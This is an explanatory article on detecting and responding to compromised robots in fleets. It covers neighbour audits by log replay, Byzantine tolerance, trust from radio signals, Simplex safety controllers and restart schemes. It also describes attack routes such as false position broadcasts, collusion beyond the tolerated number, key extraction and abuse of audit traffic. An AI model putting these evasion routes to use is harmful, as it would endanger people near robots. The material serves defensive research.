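Each robot in a group has its own computer, so an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically control the rest. The other robots can therefore do part of the monitoring. They can also be damaged if the monitoring fails. *Bounded-Time Detection and Recovery from Faults in Large-Scale, Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gandhi, 2024) cites an automated grocery packing site in London where crashed robots started a fire in 2021 that caused £35 million in damage.

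*RoboRebound* (Gandhi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which every robot must pass regular audits by its neighbours, and a small chip disables it if it doesn't.

### What one robot can do to a group

Robots in a group usually accept the data they receive from one another without checking it. In a flocking program, for example, each robot broadcasts its position and speed, and the others calculate their movements as if springs connected them. The destination pulls a robot forward, while obstacles and close neighbours push it away. If a compromised robot broadcasts false positions, the other robots steer around machines that aren't there.

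Gandhi and colleagues simulated 125 robots, 10 of them compromised. The compromised robots impersonated others and falsely reported positions between the honest robots and their destination, which kept the honest robots away from it. Even robots out of the attackers' radio range were affected, because they avoided neighbours that the false reports had misled. The researchers then looked at 34 published programs for groups of robots, including ones for warehouses, patrols and mapping, and found a variant of this weakness in every one.

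### Why copies of the controller don't help

Engineers often protect a group of computers by replication. Several computers, called replicas, run the same program on the same inputs, and the system acts only on an answer that enough of them give. Byzantine fault tolerance extends this to replicas that give false answers. According to *BTR for CPS*, a page about Gandhi's earlier research, a well-known method of this kind needs 3f + 1 replicas to hide the effects of f faulty ones, so it needs ten to tolerate three.

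There is no good place to put a moving robot's replicas. If they are all on board, someone with physical access to the robot can compromise all of them at once. If they are on other robots, each command has to wait for agreement over a radio link that cuts in and out as the robots move. In the RoboRebound simulations, the controller calculates a new command every quarter of a second, so a robot that briefly lost contact with its replicas could crash even without an attacker.

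Replication also protects only the answer. A compromised robot controls its own wheels, so it can ignore the vote and drive into a shelf.

The earlier research used bounded-time recovery, which needs fewer replicas. A car or a chemical vat has inertia, so some time passes between a fault and a catastrophe. If the system can find the faulty computer and work around it within that time, it needs only f + 1 replicas to tolerate f faulty computers. In a simulated car network, the cruise control misbehaved for only tens of milliseconds before it recovered.

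But this approach requires the other computers to know what inputs the faulty one received, and one robot can't see another's sensor readings. It then has the other computers ignore the faulty one's output, but ignoring a robot doesn't stop it from acting.

### Disabled within a fixed time

Gandhi and colleagues aim for a weaker goal, which they call bounded-time interaction. A compromised robot may misbehave, but only for a fixed time, after which a trusted part of the robot puts it in a safe state. If the robot leaves its lane and heads towards a shelf, shutting it down quickly enough prevents a crash.

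The threat model is an attacker who can reprogram up to f robots, perhaps after a few minutes in the room where the owner stores them, but who doesn't have the time or equipment to solder new wires or read secrets out of a chip.

Each robot gets two small chips with programs that nobody can change after installation. The sensor chip sits on the wires between the sensors and the main computer. The actuator chip sits between the main computer and both the motors and the radio. The main computer has no wire that could reset either chip.

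The chips forward every sensor reading, motor command and radio message without evaluating it, and add each one to a running hash, as in a tamper-evident log. When the main computer requests it, a chip returns its current hash with an authentication code, which it calculates from a key that the main computer never receives. The main computer stores the full log, which would soon outgrow the chips' 20 kilobytes of data memory.

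### Audit by replay

An audit has six steps:

1. The robot's actuator chip issues a request stamped with the time on its own clock.
2. The main computer sends a neighbour the request, the latest part of the log, the authenticated hashes, and a checkpoint, which is a record of the control program's state when that part of the log began.
3. The neighbour loads the checkpoint into its own copy of the control program, feeds in the logged sensor readings and messages, and compares the resulting commands with the logged ones.
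4. It recalculates the hashes from the log and compares them with the authenticated ones.
5. If everything matches, the neighbour's actuator chip issues a token that names both robots and repeats the time from the request.
6. The audited robot installs the token in its own actuator chip.

The actuator chip regularly counts its recent tokens. If it has tokens from fewer than f + 1 different neighbours, it puts the robot in a safe state. The neighbours can trigger this by withholding their tokens, so they don't need to send an alarm or a stop order, which an attacker could block.

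Suppose the control program stops the robot for any obstacle closer than a metre. The sensor reports an obstacle at 0.8 metres, and the attacker's code drives on. The attacker then has to get this past an honest neighbour:

| What the compromised robot does | Why it gets no token |
|---|---|
| Sends a truthful log | The replay produces "stop", but the log contains "drive" |
| Changes the command in the log to "stop" | The actuator chip's hash includes "drive" |
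| Changes the obstacle's distance to 5 metres | The sensor chip's hash includes 0.8 metres |
| Leaves the whole incident out | Neither chip's hash matches the log |
| Refuses the audit or drives out of range | Its old tokens expire |

An audit also has to start where an earlier one ended. The neighbour accepts a starting checkpoint only if it dates from start-up or f + 1 robots have already issued tokens for it, so the attacker can't hide misbehaviour by starting the log after it happened. Once a robot has enough tokens for a new checkpoint, it can delete the older part of the log.

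In the published pseudocode, the token request contains a time but the authenticated hash doesn't. Unless the builder binds the time to the hash, a robot might be able to get new tokens with an old, clean log.

*Traceable World State* (2026) describes another log that engineers can replay to reconstruct what a robot knew about its surroundings. It passed its tests on three versions of Python, which matters because a replay is useless if its result depends on the software version. Its hash chain protects the log only if the final hash stays out of the attacker's reach, which the two chips ensure in RoboRebound.

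### Why f + 1 tokens are enough

With f = 3, a robot needs four recent tokens from four different neighbours. The attacker controls at most three robots, so at least one token must come from an honest robot. An honest robot issues a token only after a successful replay, and the replay fails once the compromised robot has misbehaved, so that robot can't collect all four. It can get only two from the attacker's robots, because a chip doesn't issue tokens to its own robot.

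A monitor needs seven sensors to tolerate three false ones because it relies on a majority, but auditors don't vote. Each auditor checks whether the replay matches, and if even one honest auditor refuses to issue a token, the robot won't have enough.

However, an honest robot may need more than four neighbours. If three are compromised and refuse to issue tokens, it has to ask seven to be sure of getting four. Gandhi and colleagues allow for this in their calculations by assuming 2f + 1 requests in each round. An honest robot that often has only five others in range could therefore lose its tokens.

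An attacker might also flood honest robots with audit requests to keep them from auditing each other. The actuator chips limit how often a robot can make requests, which keeps such a flood small.

### What ran on hardware and what ran in simulation

Gandhi and colleagues added the chips to SecBot, a small wheeled robot from their laboratory, and measured how long each operation took. They tested groups of robots only in a simulator.

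| Result | Figure | How they got it |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the sensor chip | 106 lines of C | Written for the real chip |
| Program on the actuator chip | 145 lines of C | Written for the real chip |
| Price of each chip | About €3 | Price at the time |
| Hashing ten 27-byte messages | 0.144 ms | Measured on the chip |
| Calculating one authentication code | About 5.4 ms | Measured on the chip |
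| Worst-case load on the sensor chip | 5.99% | Calculated from measured times |
| Worst-case load on the actuator chip | 17.28% | Calculated from measured times |
| Growth of the log | About 0.8 kilobytes per second | Calculated for the simulated 25-robot group |
| Effect on an attack | Attacker disabled, group arrives | Simulated with 25 robots |

The two programs are short enough for one person to check line by line in about a day, which comes close to what Anderson asked of a reference monitor. They are far shorter than the drone monitor M2MON because they leave the difficult work to neighbouring robots.

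The load figures assume audits every 4 seconds, f = 3 and ten neighbours in range. The researchers calculated them by multiplying a generous time for each operation by the most times per second it should occur. This is a reasonable way to show that a cheap chip is fast enough, but it doesn't measure the load on a chip in a working group of robots.

In the simulated attack, 25 robots had 150 seconds to reach a destination in an arena 100 metres square. After 15 seconds, one robot began to broadcast false positions under the names of the others. Without RoboRebound, the attacker kept the honest robots away from the destination until the end of the run. With RoboRebound, the attacker disturbed the group briefly, failed its audits and lost its tokens, and the honest robots finished in roughly the same place as in a run without an attack. In the simulations used to measure costs, with up to 324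 robots, no robot crashed and RoboRebound never disabled an honest one. Most of those runs lasted 50 seconds, so they give little evidence about false alarms over a whole working day.

Only one robot attacked in this test, so only the argument about tokens supports the claim that the system withstands three conspiring robots. Gandhi and colleagues present the attack as an illustration and agree that it proves nothing about security in general.

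Audits add a lot of radio traffic. The flocking program alone sends about 0.15 kilobits per second from each robot. Sending the log to four auditors takes roughly

0.8 kilobytes × 8 × 4 ≈ 26 kilobits per second,

or about 170 times as much. An ordinary Wi-Fi link can carry this easily. But Gandhi and colleagues mention that some robots have radios that carry only a few kilobits per second, and those robots couldn't use the system without a much smaller log.

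### How far a robot gets before its tokens expire

The fixed time in bounded-time interaction is the lifetime of a token. Gandhi and colleagues don't give a figure for it, but say it must be longer than the interval between audits, which was 4 seconds in most of their simulations.

Suppose a token lasts 6 seconds:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The compromised robot requests an audit while it is still behaving, and gets four tokens stamped 0 s |
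| 0.1 s | It turns towards a shelf |
| 4 s | It requests the next audit, and the honest neighbours refuse |
| 6 s | The tokens expire, and the actuator chip disables the robot |

The neighbouring robots detect the misbehaviour after 4 seconds, but the compromised robot keeps moving until its tokens run out. The attacker can choose when to start, presumably just after an audit.

The online supermarket Ocado's warehouse robots, which Gandhi and colleagues use as an example, can move at 8 metres per second. A robot at that speed covers 32 metres between audits and about 47 metres before the tokens in this example expire, and it would hit something long before then. The simulated robots took most of 150 seconds to cross the arena, which means they averaged at most about 1 metre per second, so the experiment doesn't show how the system copes with fast robots.

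More frequent audits would help. If the load on the actuator chip grows in proportion to the number of audits, one audit per second would take about two-thirds of the chip's time, and the fast robot would still cover 8 metres between audits. A better chip could support more frequent audits, but each audit also needs time for the radio messages and the replay.

A fast robot therefore still needs a local check that reacts within a fraction of a second, such as a laser scanner wired to the brakes. Audits are better suited to slower harm. A robot that spreads false positions or puts goods on the wrong shelves does little damage in six seconds but could do a lot in a week. Gandhi and colleagues concede that in some uses the window is long enough for lasting damage, and suggest keeping the robots farther apart.

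### Misbehaviour, not compromise

RoboRebound detects a compromise only when the robot does something the genuine program wouldn't have done. An intruder who leaves the robot's behavior unchanged for a month passes every audit that month, then has one token lifetime to act. This limit is sensible for preventing physical harm, since a compromised robot that behaves exactly as a healthy one would isn't hurting anyone.

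Auditing offers less protection against spying. The actuator chip logs ordinary radio messages, so an auditor would notice if a robot sent out a recording of a meeting. But the chip doesn't log messages marked as audit traffic, because each audit would then make the next log longer. If a compromised robot marked a recording as audit traffic, honest robots wouldn't mistake it for an ordinary message, but an attacker with a receiver nearby could presumably still read it. The owner would therefore need another way to limit what the robot sends under that label.

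The replay also doesn't detect false information that arrives through the proper channels. SecBot navigates by satellite, so if someone transmits a false signal, the sensor chip records the false position, the control program responds to it correctly, and every auditor gets the same result. An order sent from a dispatcher's stolen account would pass for the same reason.

Replay works only if the control program always produces the same commands from the same inputs. The flocking program easily meets this condition because it is a set of equations. A language model that picks its words partly at random could give a different plan in every replay. Engineers can make some of these programs repeatable by recording the random numbers they use, but the numbers would have to come from a trusted chip. Otherwise, an attacker could try many numbers and keep one that suits the attack.

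Even a repeatable model may take too much computing to replay. With f = 3, each robot needs four audits per round, so on average it also carries out four, and does about five times as much computing as its own work needs. That hardly matters for a few equations, but a robot that already uses its whole graphics processor to run a vision-language-action model can't run four more.

Cameras and laser scanners also produce more data than a €3 sensor chip can hash. Gandhi and colleagues suggest a more powerful trusted device, whose software might then need formal verification. Most robots from the earlier sections, including the Unitree G1, would need such a device.

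The system also depends on radio contact between robots, so a robot that works alone has no auditors. Compromised robots could surround an honest one to cut it off, though Gandhi and colleagues consider this unlikely because radio signals usually reach past the nearest few robots. Jamming looks like a more practical attack. Anyone who could block the radio for longer than a token's lifetime would stop the whole group at once. In a warehouse this would cost money, but for drones it could be dangerous, depending on their safe state.

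### When one flaw opens every robot

The guarantee holds only while the attacker controls no more than f robots. That is plausible for a thief who has to handle each robot in person, but much less so for someone who attacks over the network, because the robots in a fleet usually run the same software and a flaw that lets an attacker into one will probably let them into all. Laflamme's G1 could already attack another G1 nearby.

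With f = 3, five compromised robots can defeat the audits. Each can collect four tokens from the other four, so none loses its tokens, whatever it does. The owner can choose a larger f, but then every robot needs more neighbours and sends more traffic.

An attack could spread through the audit. If a malformed message takes over a robot through a bug in its control program, the log contains that message, and the auditor feeds it to its own copy of the same program. The auditor should therefore run the replay in isolation from its other software, for example in a separate partition on a verified kernel. Gandhi and colleagues don't discuss this case, since they assume the attacker reaches only a limited number of robots.

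The fleet's keys are another shared weakness. All the chips in a group hold the same master key, which they use to protect each mission's key. If someone extracted the master key from one stolen robot, they could forge tokens for every robot in the group. The researchers assume this won't happen, because it would take time and laboratory equipment. A separate key for each robot would complicate the design, but it would be safer for a fleet that works in public places and occasionally loses a robot.

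### Judging neighbours by their movements

*Distributed Intrusion Detection for the Security of Societies of Robots* (Fagiolini, Dini and Bicchi, 2011) describes an older approach, in which robots watch how their neighbours move and compare this with traffic rules they all share. This approach needs neither special chips nor access to another robot's log.

In one example, forklifts in a warehouse have to give way to any forklift that approaches from the right. If a forklift slows down, it may be giving way correctly, or an attacker may be using it to block the aisle. A neighbouring forklift can tell the difference if it can see the whole area to the right of the one slowing down, but a shelf or another forklift often blocks its view.

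The monitor handles this by working out what would have to be true for the behaviour to be correct:

1. It lists everything the observed robot could properly do, given what the monitor can and can't see.
2. It watches what the robot does, and discards the possibilities that don't fit.
3. It draws a conclusion about the hidden area. If the forklift slowed down, there must be another one out of sight on its right. If it kept going, the hidden area must be empty.
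4. It shares this conclusion with the other monitors, which may be able to see that area.

Each monitor combines the conclusions it receives with its own and keeps only the explanations of the observed robot's behavior that fit all of them. If none remains, the robot has broken the rules. Fagiolini and colleagues prove that all the monitors reach the same result as a single observer with everyone's information. This takes at most as many rounds of exchange as there are radio hops between the two monitors that are furthest apart.

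They illustrate this with a car that stays in the second lane of a motorway although the lane to its right is free. None of the four cars watching it can see enough to determine that it has broken the rules. After two rounds of messages, two of them can, and after a third round the other two can as well.

A small deviation can still escape. Suppose an attacker makes a forklift accelerate more slowly than it should by a fraction α. Over a short observation period T, its speed then differs from the correct one by about

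μ · (v_max − v) · T · α

where v is its present speed, v_max its top speed, and μ a setting for how quickly it approaches that top speed. With μ = 0.5 per second, a top speed of 2 metres per second, a standing start and T = 0.2 seconds, the difference is 0.2 · α metres per second. If the monitor can measure speed only to within 0.05 metres per second, it misses any reduction of less than a quarter.

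Unlike RoboRebound, the method assumes that every monitor reports honestly and that no robot covers for another. A compromised monitor can make an innocent forklift look guilty by falsely reporting that the hidden area is empty, or make a guilty one look innocent by falsely reporting another forklift there. Fagiolini and colleagues mention promising preliminary work on false reports but leave the problem for later. Their results come from worked examples and simulations.

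Watching a robot from outside can catch attacks that replaying its log misses. If a false satellite signal leads a robot off its lane, its log shows nothing wrong, but a neighbouring robot with a camera can see that it is in the wrong place. The neighbouring robot can also check a robot from another manufacturer without a copy of its control program, as long as both follow the same traffic rules.

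### Neighbours that lie

*Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* (2023) addresses monitors that lie. In its protocol, a robot that sees a neighbour misbehave sends an accusation to the rest of the group, but a compromised robot can also accuse an innocent neighbour.

If honest robots accuse only robots that have misbehaved, every accusation involves at least one compromised robot, either the accused or the accuser. If A accuses B and C accuses D, at least two of the four must be compromised, though nobody knows yet which ones. The protocol uses a graph-matching algorithm to find separate pairs like these, and uses them to compute a list of robots to ignore.

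This lets the group be less well connected. For tasks in which robots repeatedly combine their neighbours' values, an earlier method called W-MSR may need a network that stays connected after the loss of any 2F robots, where F is the number of compromised ones. The accusation protocol needs a network that stays connected after the loss of any F. With F = 3, this means three robots rather than six. New information also spreads even if only one honest robot has observed it, whereas W-MSR needs F + 1 observers. The researchers tested the protocol with hundreds of robots on tracking, localisation and clock synchronisation.

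The logic depends on uncompromised robots never making a false accusation. A robot with a dirty camera might wrongly accuse an uncompromised neighbour, and the group would then count at least one of the two as compromised.

*Who to Trust in Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a system that estimates how far to trust each robot and each object the robots report by checking their reports against one another. The system allows for mistakes by uncompromised robots, whose detectors sometimes miss objects or confuse one with another, so a single disagreement proves little. If uncompromised robots overlook a person in plain view 10% of the time, one robot's failure to report that person is almost no evidence that it has been compromised. But if one robot reports a person and three others with a clear view and independent errors report nobody, the chance that all three overlooked a person who was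 there is only 0.1%, and the robot that reported the person becomes suspect.

### Trust from radio signals

In a Sybil attack, a compromised robot pretends to be many robots, which gives it many votes. *Crowd Vetting* (Mallmann-Trenn, Cavorsi and Gil, 2020) shows that robots can detect such attackers with high probability by asking their neighbours which robots' data they trust. The number of rounds this takes depends on communication quality and the proportion of honest robots.

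A robot can use radio signals to check whether the other robots it hears are separate machines. A signal reflects off walls and floors on its way to the receiver, which leaves a pattern that depends on where the sender is. If ten supposed robots all produce the same pattern, they are probably one transmitter. An attacker can change the contents of a message much more easily than the path the signal takes.

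A single reading is unreliable, however. Suppose it classifies a sender correctly 70% of the time, and the errors are independent. A robot that goes by the majority of 21 readings is right about 97% of the time, but at two readings per second it has to wait more than ten seconds. *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Robot Systems* (Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off. Its protocol lets the designer adjust how confident a robot is in its judgement of its neighbours, to favour either close coordination or a quick result. Ballotta and colleagues prove that under mild assumptions the protocol works against any number of malicious robots, whereas RoboRebound's guarantee covers only up to f.

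*Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* (2026) uses such signals to exclude untrusted neighbours. A robot examines the radio channel to detect Sybil attacks, and how fast messages arrive to detect attacks that inject false messages. The paper includes proofs of safety and performance, and its complete method was tested on real robots, unlike RoboRebound's.

These systems differ most in what they do to the offender:

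| System | What the robots check | If some robots lie | What happens to the offender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagiolini and colleagues | Movement against traffic rules | No protection | The group agrees that it has broken a rule |
| *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale* | Misbehaviour that a neighbour reports | Tolerates up to F compromised robots | The others ignore it |
| *Safe Multi-Robot Collaboration With Uniform Exclusion Using Trust* | Radio signals and message rates | Each robot uses its own measurements | The others exclude it |
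| RoboRebound | Replayed logs | Tolerates up to f compromised robots | Its own actuator chip disables it |

Ignoring a compromised robot protects the group's decisions, and that may be enough for a team mapping a field. But in a warehouse, a forklift that the other robots ignore can still drive into a shelf. The other robots also have to keep avoiding it, using their own sensors because the position it broadcasts may be false.

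## What happens after an alarm

An alarm protects people only once something slows or stops the robot, takes control from the attacker or gets everyone out of the way. A monitor can cut the power, order a controlled stop, switch to a simpler controller, restart the computer from clean software or alert a person. The right choice depends mostly on what the robot does when its motors lose power.

### Cutting the power or braking first

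Cutting the power is the simplest response because a relay can do it without any software. This is a category 0 stop in the machine safety standard IEC 60204-1. In a category 1 stop, the motors brake the machine first and lose power once it has stopped. In a category 2 stop, the motors stay on and hold the machine in place.

Industrial arms handle a power cut well because their joints usually have spring-loaded brakes that engage when the power fails, while a drone that loses power falls and a legged robot collapses.

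A controlled stop is gentler than cutting the power, but it depends on the software that drives the motors. If an attacker controls that software, an order to brake may have no effect. The monitor can therefore order the stop, check its own sensor, and cut the power if the robot is still moving half a second later. An arm that keeps moving at 1 metre per second travels another 50 centimetres in that time.

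### Robots that fall over

An emergency stop can itself cause an accident when the robot has four legs. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* explains that such a robot keeps its balance by correcting its movements 100 to 1,000 times a second. If its motors stop mid-stride on a staircase, it falls, possibly onto someone below. Even a 50-millisecond delay in communication can make it miss a step.

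The survey cites a system that predicted falls with 95% accuracy, 395 milliseconds in advance. It also reports that a robot hits the ground about three times as fast in an uncontrolled fall as in a controlled descent, and so with about nine times the energy. A legged robot should therefore use the remaining time to crouch or sit down. In 395 milliseconds a person has barely begun to react, but a controller that runs 1,000 times a second can make 395 corrections.

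According to the survey, a robot may fall within 100 milliseconds of an injected command that changes its gait, and within 200 milliseconds of losing its radio link on stairs. Some of the survey's timings are the author's inferences, not measurements. But even if both falls took three times as long, an operator would rarely be fast enough to prevent them. Operators are more useful against slower attacks, such as a false satellite signal that takes 10 to 60 seconds to lead a robot into a dangerous area.

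Crouching safely requires software that can still balance the robot. The survey found only one defence designed for four-legged robots that researchers had tested on a real one. That defence keeps the robot stable when remote commands arrive up to half a second late, which is a different problem from taking over after a hijacking.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture gives a machine a second controller for emergencies. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012), in *S3A*, describe its three parts:

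- The complex controller normally runs the machine. It performs well but is too complicated to verify.
- The safety controller does little beyond keeping the machine safe, and is simple enough to verify.
- The decision module chooses which controller's commands reach the motors.

*A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) explains that both controllers receive the sensor readings and calculate commands all the time, so the safety controller can take over at once. *A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (2022) gives the example of one vehicle following another. When the gap gets too small, the safety controller takes over and slows the rear vehicle until the gap has grown. The example assumes that the safety controller has no faults.

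The decision module must switch while the robot can still avoid a collision. Suppose a robot approaches a wall at 3 metres per second and, as in the earlier braking example, needs 1.5 metres to stop. Once it is 1.4 metres from the wall, no controller can prevent the collision. If the module decides ten times a second, the robot can cover 0.3 metres between decisions, so the module has to switch at a distance of at least 1.8 metres.

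A state from which the safety controller can keep the machine safe is called recoverable. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, find such states for machines with many moving parts by calculating one number:

V(x) = xᵀ · P · x

Here x lists the machine's positions and speeds, measured from its resting point, and P is a matrix that the engineers choose together with the safety controller. They choose it so that V always falls while the safety controller is running and every state with V below 1 is safe. If V starts below 1, it then stays below 1. The calculation relies on linear equations, which only approximate most robots.

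In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) used a region of this kind for a pendulum that a motor has to keep upright. For a wheeled rover with a camera and a laser scanner, they instead set limits, such as a top speed and a minimum distance from obstacles. Both machines ran a neural network under Linux in one isolated part of a chip. The monitor and safety controller ran in another part, which also handled the sensors and motors. Nesti and colleagues report that the design dealt effectively with the network's unsafe behaviour.

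They warn that frequent switching between controllers can make a machine unstable. The module can avoid this by leaving a gap between the two switching distances, for example by switching to the safety controller at 1.8 metres from the wall and back only at 2.5. Their monitor returns control when it calculates that this is safe. That makes sense after a neural network has misread one image, but an intruder in the software is still there after the robot has backed away from the wall. A designer who expects attackers should keep the safety controller in charge until somebody has checked the software.

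The safety controller also needs protection. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design covers only faults in the complex controller, and that a fault in the operating system can crash the safety controller too. Mohan and colleagues therefore put the safety controller and decision module on separate hardware. The module also timed each run of the control program, because an attacker's code takes time to run. On a test pendulum, it could detect changes as small as 0.6 microseconds. This timing check works for simple programs that take nearly the same time in every cycle, so it would be much harder to apply to a program that interprets camera images.

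Mohan and colleagues designed the system for attacks like Stuxnet, a worm that infected industrial controllers. Stuxnet drove motors at frequencies such as 1,410 and 2 hertz, outside their normal range of 807 to 1,210, while operators saw normal readings. A decision module on separate hardware, with its own speed sensor, could have refused those commands. The module would not have stopped an attack that kept the motors within their normal range but still spoiled the product.

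A legged robot's safety controller has to balance the robot, so it is much harder to keep simple than a program that applies the brakes.

### Restarting from clean software

Restarting a computer removes an attacker's code from its memory, if the computer then loads software that the attacker couldn't alter. Abdi and colleagues built a system that does this on a schedule, without waiting for an alarm:

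1. A separate timer, which an attacker can't stop, restarts the computer.
2. The computer loads its software from read-only memory and keeps its network connections off.
3. The safety controller steadies the machine. Meanwhile, another program calculates how long the machine would stay safe and recoverable even if an attacker took full control and did the worst possible thing.
4. That program sets the timer for the next restart. The timer accepts only one setting per restart, so an attacker can't postpone it later.
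5. The computer opens its connections, and the normal controller runs until the timer expires.

If the machine is too close to danger for any safe restart time, the safety controller stays in charge until there is enough margin. The system can limit the damage from attacks that no monitor detects, but its cost depends on how quickly the machine can get into trouble. Abdi and colleagues compared a laboratory helicopter with a simulated system for heating and cooling a warehouse:

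| | Laboratory helicopter | Warehouse temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Longest safe time between restarts | 1.23 s | 6,235 s |
| Time to restart | 0.39 s (measured) | 10 s (assumed) |
| Share of time the normal controller is available | 64.3% | 99.9% |

During a restart, the motors keep carrying out the last command they received. On a walking robot, a 390-millisecond restart would use up nearly all of the 395-millisecond warning before a fall. A robot arm, by contrast, can apply its brakes and wait for the restart to finish.

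A restart also brings back the flaw that let the attacker in, and Abdi and colleagues warn that restarting alone may make it easier for the attacker to get back in. The computer should therefore stay off the network after an alarm until somebody has fixed the flaw.

### Matching the response to the robot

| Response | Arm | Drone | Legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Usually safe, since the brakes hold it | Falls, unless it has a parachute | Falls |
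| Controlled stop | Good, with a power cut as backup | Hovers or lands, if trusted software can fly it | Crouches or sits, if trusted software can balance it |
| Switch to a safety controller | Useful if a sudden stop is dangerous | Probably the best first response | Probably the best first response, but hard to build |
| Restart | Fine with the brakes on | Best after landing | Best after sitting down |
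| Alert a person | Useful against slow sabotage | Too slow to prevent most crashes | Too slow to prevent most falls |

The responses work best in sequence. A legged robot's safety controller might take over, walk the robot off the stairs and sit it down. A relay can then cut the power to the legs, and a person can investigate. An arm can usually brake immediately, but if it is pressing someone against a wall, it should release them first.

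### How many alarms are real

Every response has a cost when the alarm is false. Suppose a monitor makes ten checks a second, and each check has a one-in-a-million chance of raising a false alarm. A day has 86,400 seconds, so if every alarm stops the robot, it makes

10 × 86,400 × 0.000001 = 0.864 false stops per day.

Suppose also that one robot-day in 10,000 sees a real compromise, and that the monitor catches every one. The share of alarms that are real is then

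0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.864) ≈ 0.012%,

or about one in 8,600. A company with 100 of these robots would have about 86 false stops a day and one real compromise every 100 days. Whoever answers the alarms would soon stop taking them seriously.

A false-positive rate of one in a million is optimistic. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* lists learning-based detectors with rates of roughly 1% to 2%. The rate for RIDPS, the ROS 2 detector, is 1.8%. If that rate applied to every check, a monitor running ten checks a second would raise more than 15,000 false alarms a day.

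Robots can make fewer false stops by waiting for two failed checks in a row, which delays stopping by a tenth of a second. Errors that close together are rarely independent, because cold grease that disturbs one reading will still be there for the next. If one false reading in ten is followed by another, false stops become ten times rarer. If the errors were independent, false stops would become a million times rarer, and 99% of stops would be real.

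Two different monitors are less likely to make the same mistake. The robot might stop only if its motion monitor and the meter on its power cable both raise an alarm. They can still err together, for example when the robot picks up an unusually heavy box. Suppose this happens with one in 100 of the motion monitor's false alarms:

| When the robot stops | False stops per robot per day | Share of stops that are real |
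|---|---|---|
| After one failed check | 0.864 | 0.012% |
| After two in a row, if a second error follows one time in ten | 0.0864 | 0.12% |
| When two monitors agree, if they share 1% of false alarms | 0.00864 | 1.1% |
| After two failed checks with fully independent errors | 0.00000086 | 99% |

The table assumes that the monitors catch every attack. If each catches 90% of attacks and their misses are independent, the two will both detect an attack only 81% of the time. An attacker can also prevent the stop by deceiving just one monitor.

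The quadruped survey describes a hypothetical attack that slightly disturbs the laser data, the operator's video and the timing of the legs. Each disturbance stays below its own alarm level, but together they make the robot fall on the stairs. The survey proposes monitors that combine such weak signs.

Suppose three signs are each 20 times as common during an attack as in normal operation. If they occur independently of each other, both during attacks and in normal operation, together they multiply the odds of an attack by 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000. Odds of 1 to 10,000 then become 0.8 to 1, or a 44% chance. But if a poor radio link usually causes two of the signs at once, the second adds almost no evidence. The odds then rise only 400-fold, to a chance of about 4%.

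A graded response makes each false alarm less disruptive, though it doesn't make false alarms rarer. After one failed check, the robot could slow to walking pace for ten seconds while the monitor runs a slower test, such as attestation, and stop only if that fails too. At 0.864 false alarms a day, the robot would lose less than nine seconds a day to slow movement. RIDPS also responds in stages, from writing a log entry to active countermeasures. However, a hijacked robot keeps moving during those ten seconds, and something outside the attacker's control has to enforce the lower speed.

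The survey describes a filter that could do this. It changes a dangerous command just enough to keep the robot within a safe region. For example, a filter might keep a robot at least 1 metre from a person by limiting its speed towards them:

speed ≤ α · (distance − 1)

With α = 1 per second, the robot may approach at 2 metres per second from 3 metres away, but at 0.5 metres per second from 1.5 metres away. If a hijacked controller commands 3 metres per second, the filter reduces the speed to the limit for the current distance. An unnecessary intervention therefore slows the robot a little rather than losing a shift's production. The filter fails if the attacker can falsify the distance measurement.

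### Removing one program and keeping the rest

Stopping everything can do harm even when the alarm is correct. *Resolving Availability and Run-time Integrity Conflicts in Real-Time Embedded Systems* (Caulfield, Kamran and Asokan, 2026) gives the example of a pump that injects medicine and receives commands over a network. If an attacker hijacks the pump's network program, restarting the pump interrupts the treatment, but only logging the attack lets the hijacked program continue.

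Their system, PAIR, removes only the hijacked program. It keeps a list of programs that may run and relies on a separate monitor that checks control flow:

1. The monitor reports that a program has made a forbidden jump.
2. PAIR's hardware takes the program off the list and interrupts the processor with a signal that software can't block.
3. The operating system ends the program and runs another one from the list.
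4. If anything tries to start the removed program again, even the operating system, the hardware interrupts it.
5. The program returns to the list only after a trusted software update.

Caulfield and colleagues simulated a pump with four programs, which handled dosing, temperature, communication and the display. An attack on the communication program triggered PAIR after 10.7 milliseconds. The other three programs still finished, so the patient would have received the full dose. The dosing program finished about 1.1 milliseconds earlier than without an attack, because the hijacked program was no longer using the processor.

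Ending a program and switching to another took about 136 microseconds, only 3.5 of which came from PAIR's interrupt. In the test programs, PAIR and the monitor together increased memory use by at most 2.3%, nearly all of it from the monitor. These overheads are small, but the prototype ran on a small single-core chip, not the kind of computer that runs a humanoid.

A robot with a similar system could lose its speech program and keep walking. But if the attacker hijacks the program that balances the robot, removing it makes the robot fall. Caulfield and colleagues leave such critical programs for future work and suggest running them once more before removal. A safety controller that takes over the balancing would probably be better, since running the hijacked program again could give the attacker another chance.

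PAIR also assumes that programs don't depend on one another. If a program holds a lock on shared data when PAIR removes it, others may wait for that data forever. A hijacked communication program could perhaps also write a false dose to shared data before PAIR removes the program, and the dosing program would then deliver that dose. After a false alarm, a healthy program stays off until the next update.

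### Alarms that an attacker sets off

An attacker who can't steer a robot may still be able to make it stop. The quadruped survey notes that a flood of false messages can trigger a safety shutdown. False obstacles can do the same, and a safety stop on a staircase could throw a legged robot off balance and cause an injury.

Designers can make it less rewarding for attackers to trigger false alarms by choosing a response that does little harm when the alarm is false. A delivery robot that slows down and pulls over is a less attractive target than one that freezes in a doorway. Designers can also require evidence from two independent sensors before a drastic response, so that an attacker has to deceive both. Remote stop commands should require a valid key, but anyone who can reach the robot should be able to use its red stop button.

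A robot needs a separate rule for repeated alarms. If it restarts after each one, an attacker can keep it restarting all day. Instead, it could go to a safe place after, say, the third alarm in an hour and wait for a technician. The owner still loses the use of the robot for the afternoon, but the technician gets a chance to find the cause.

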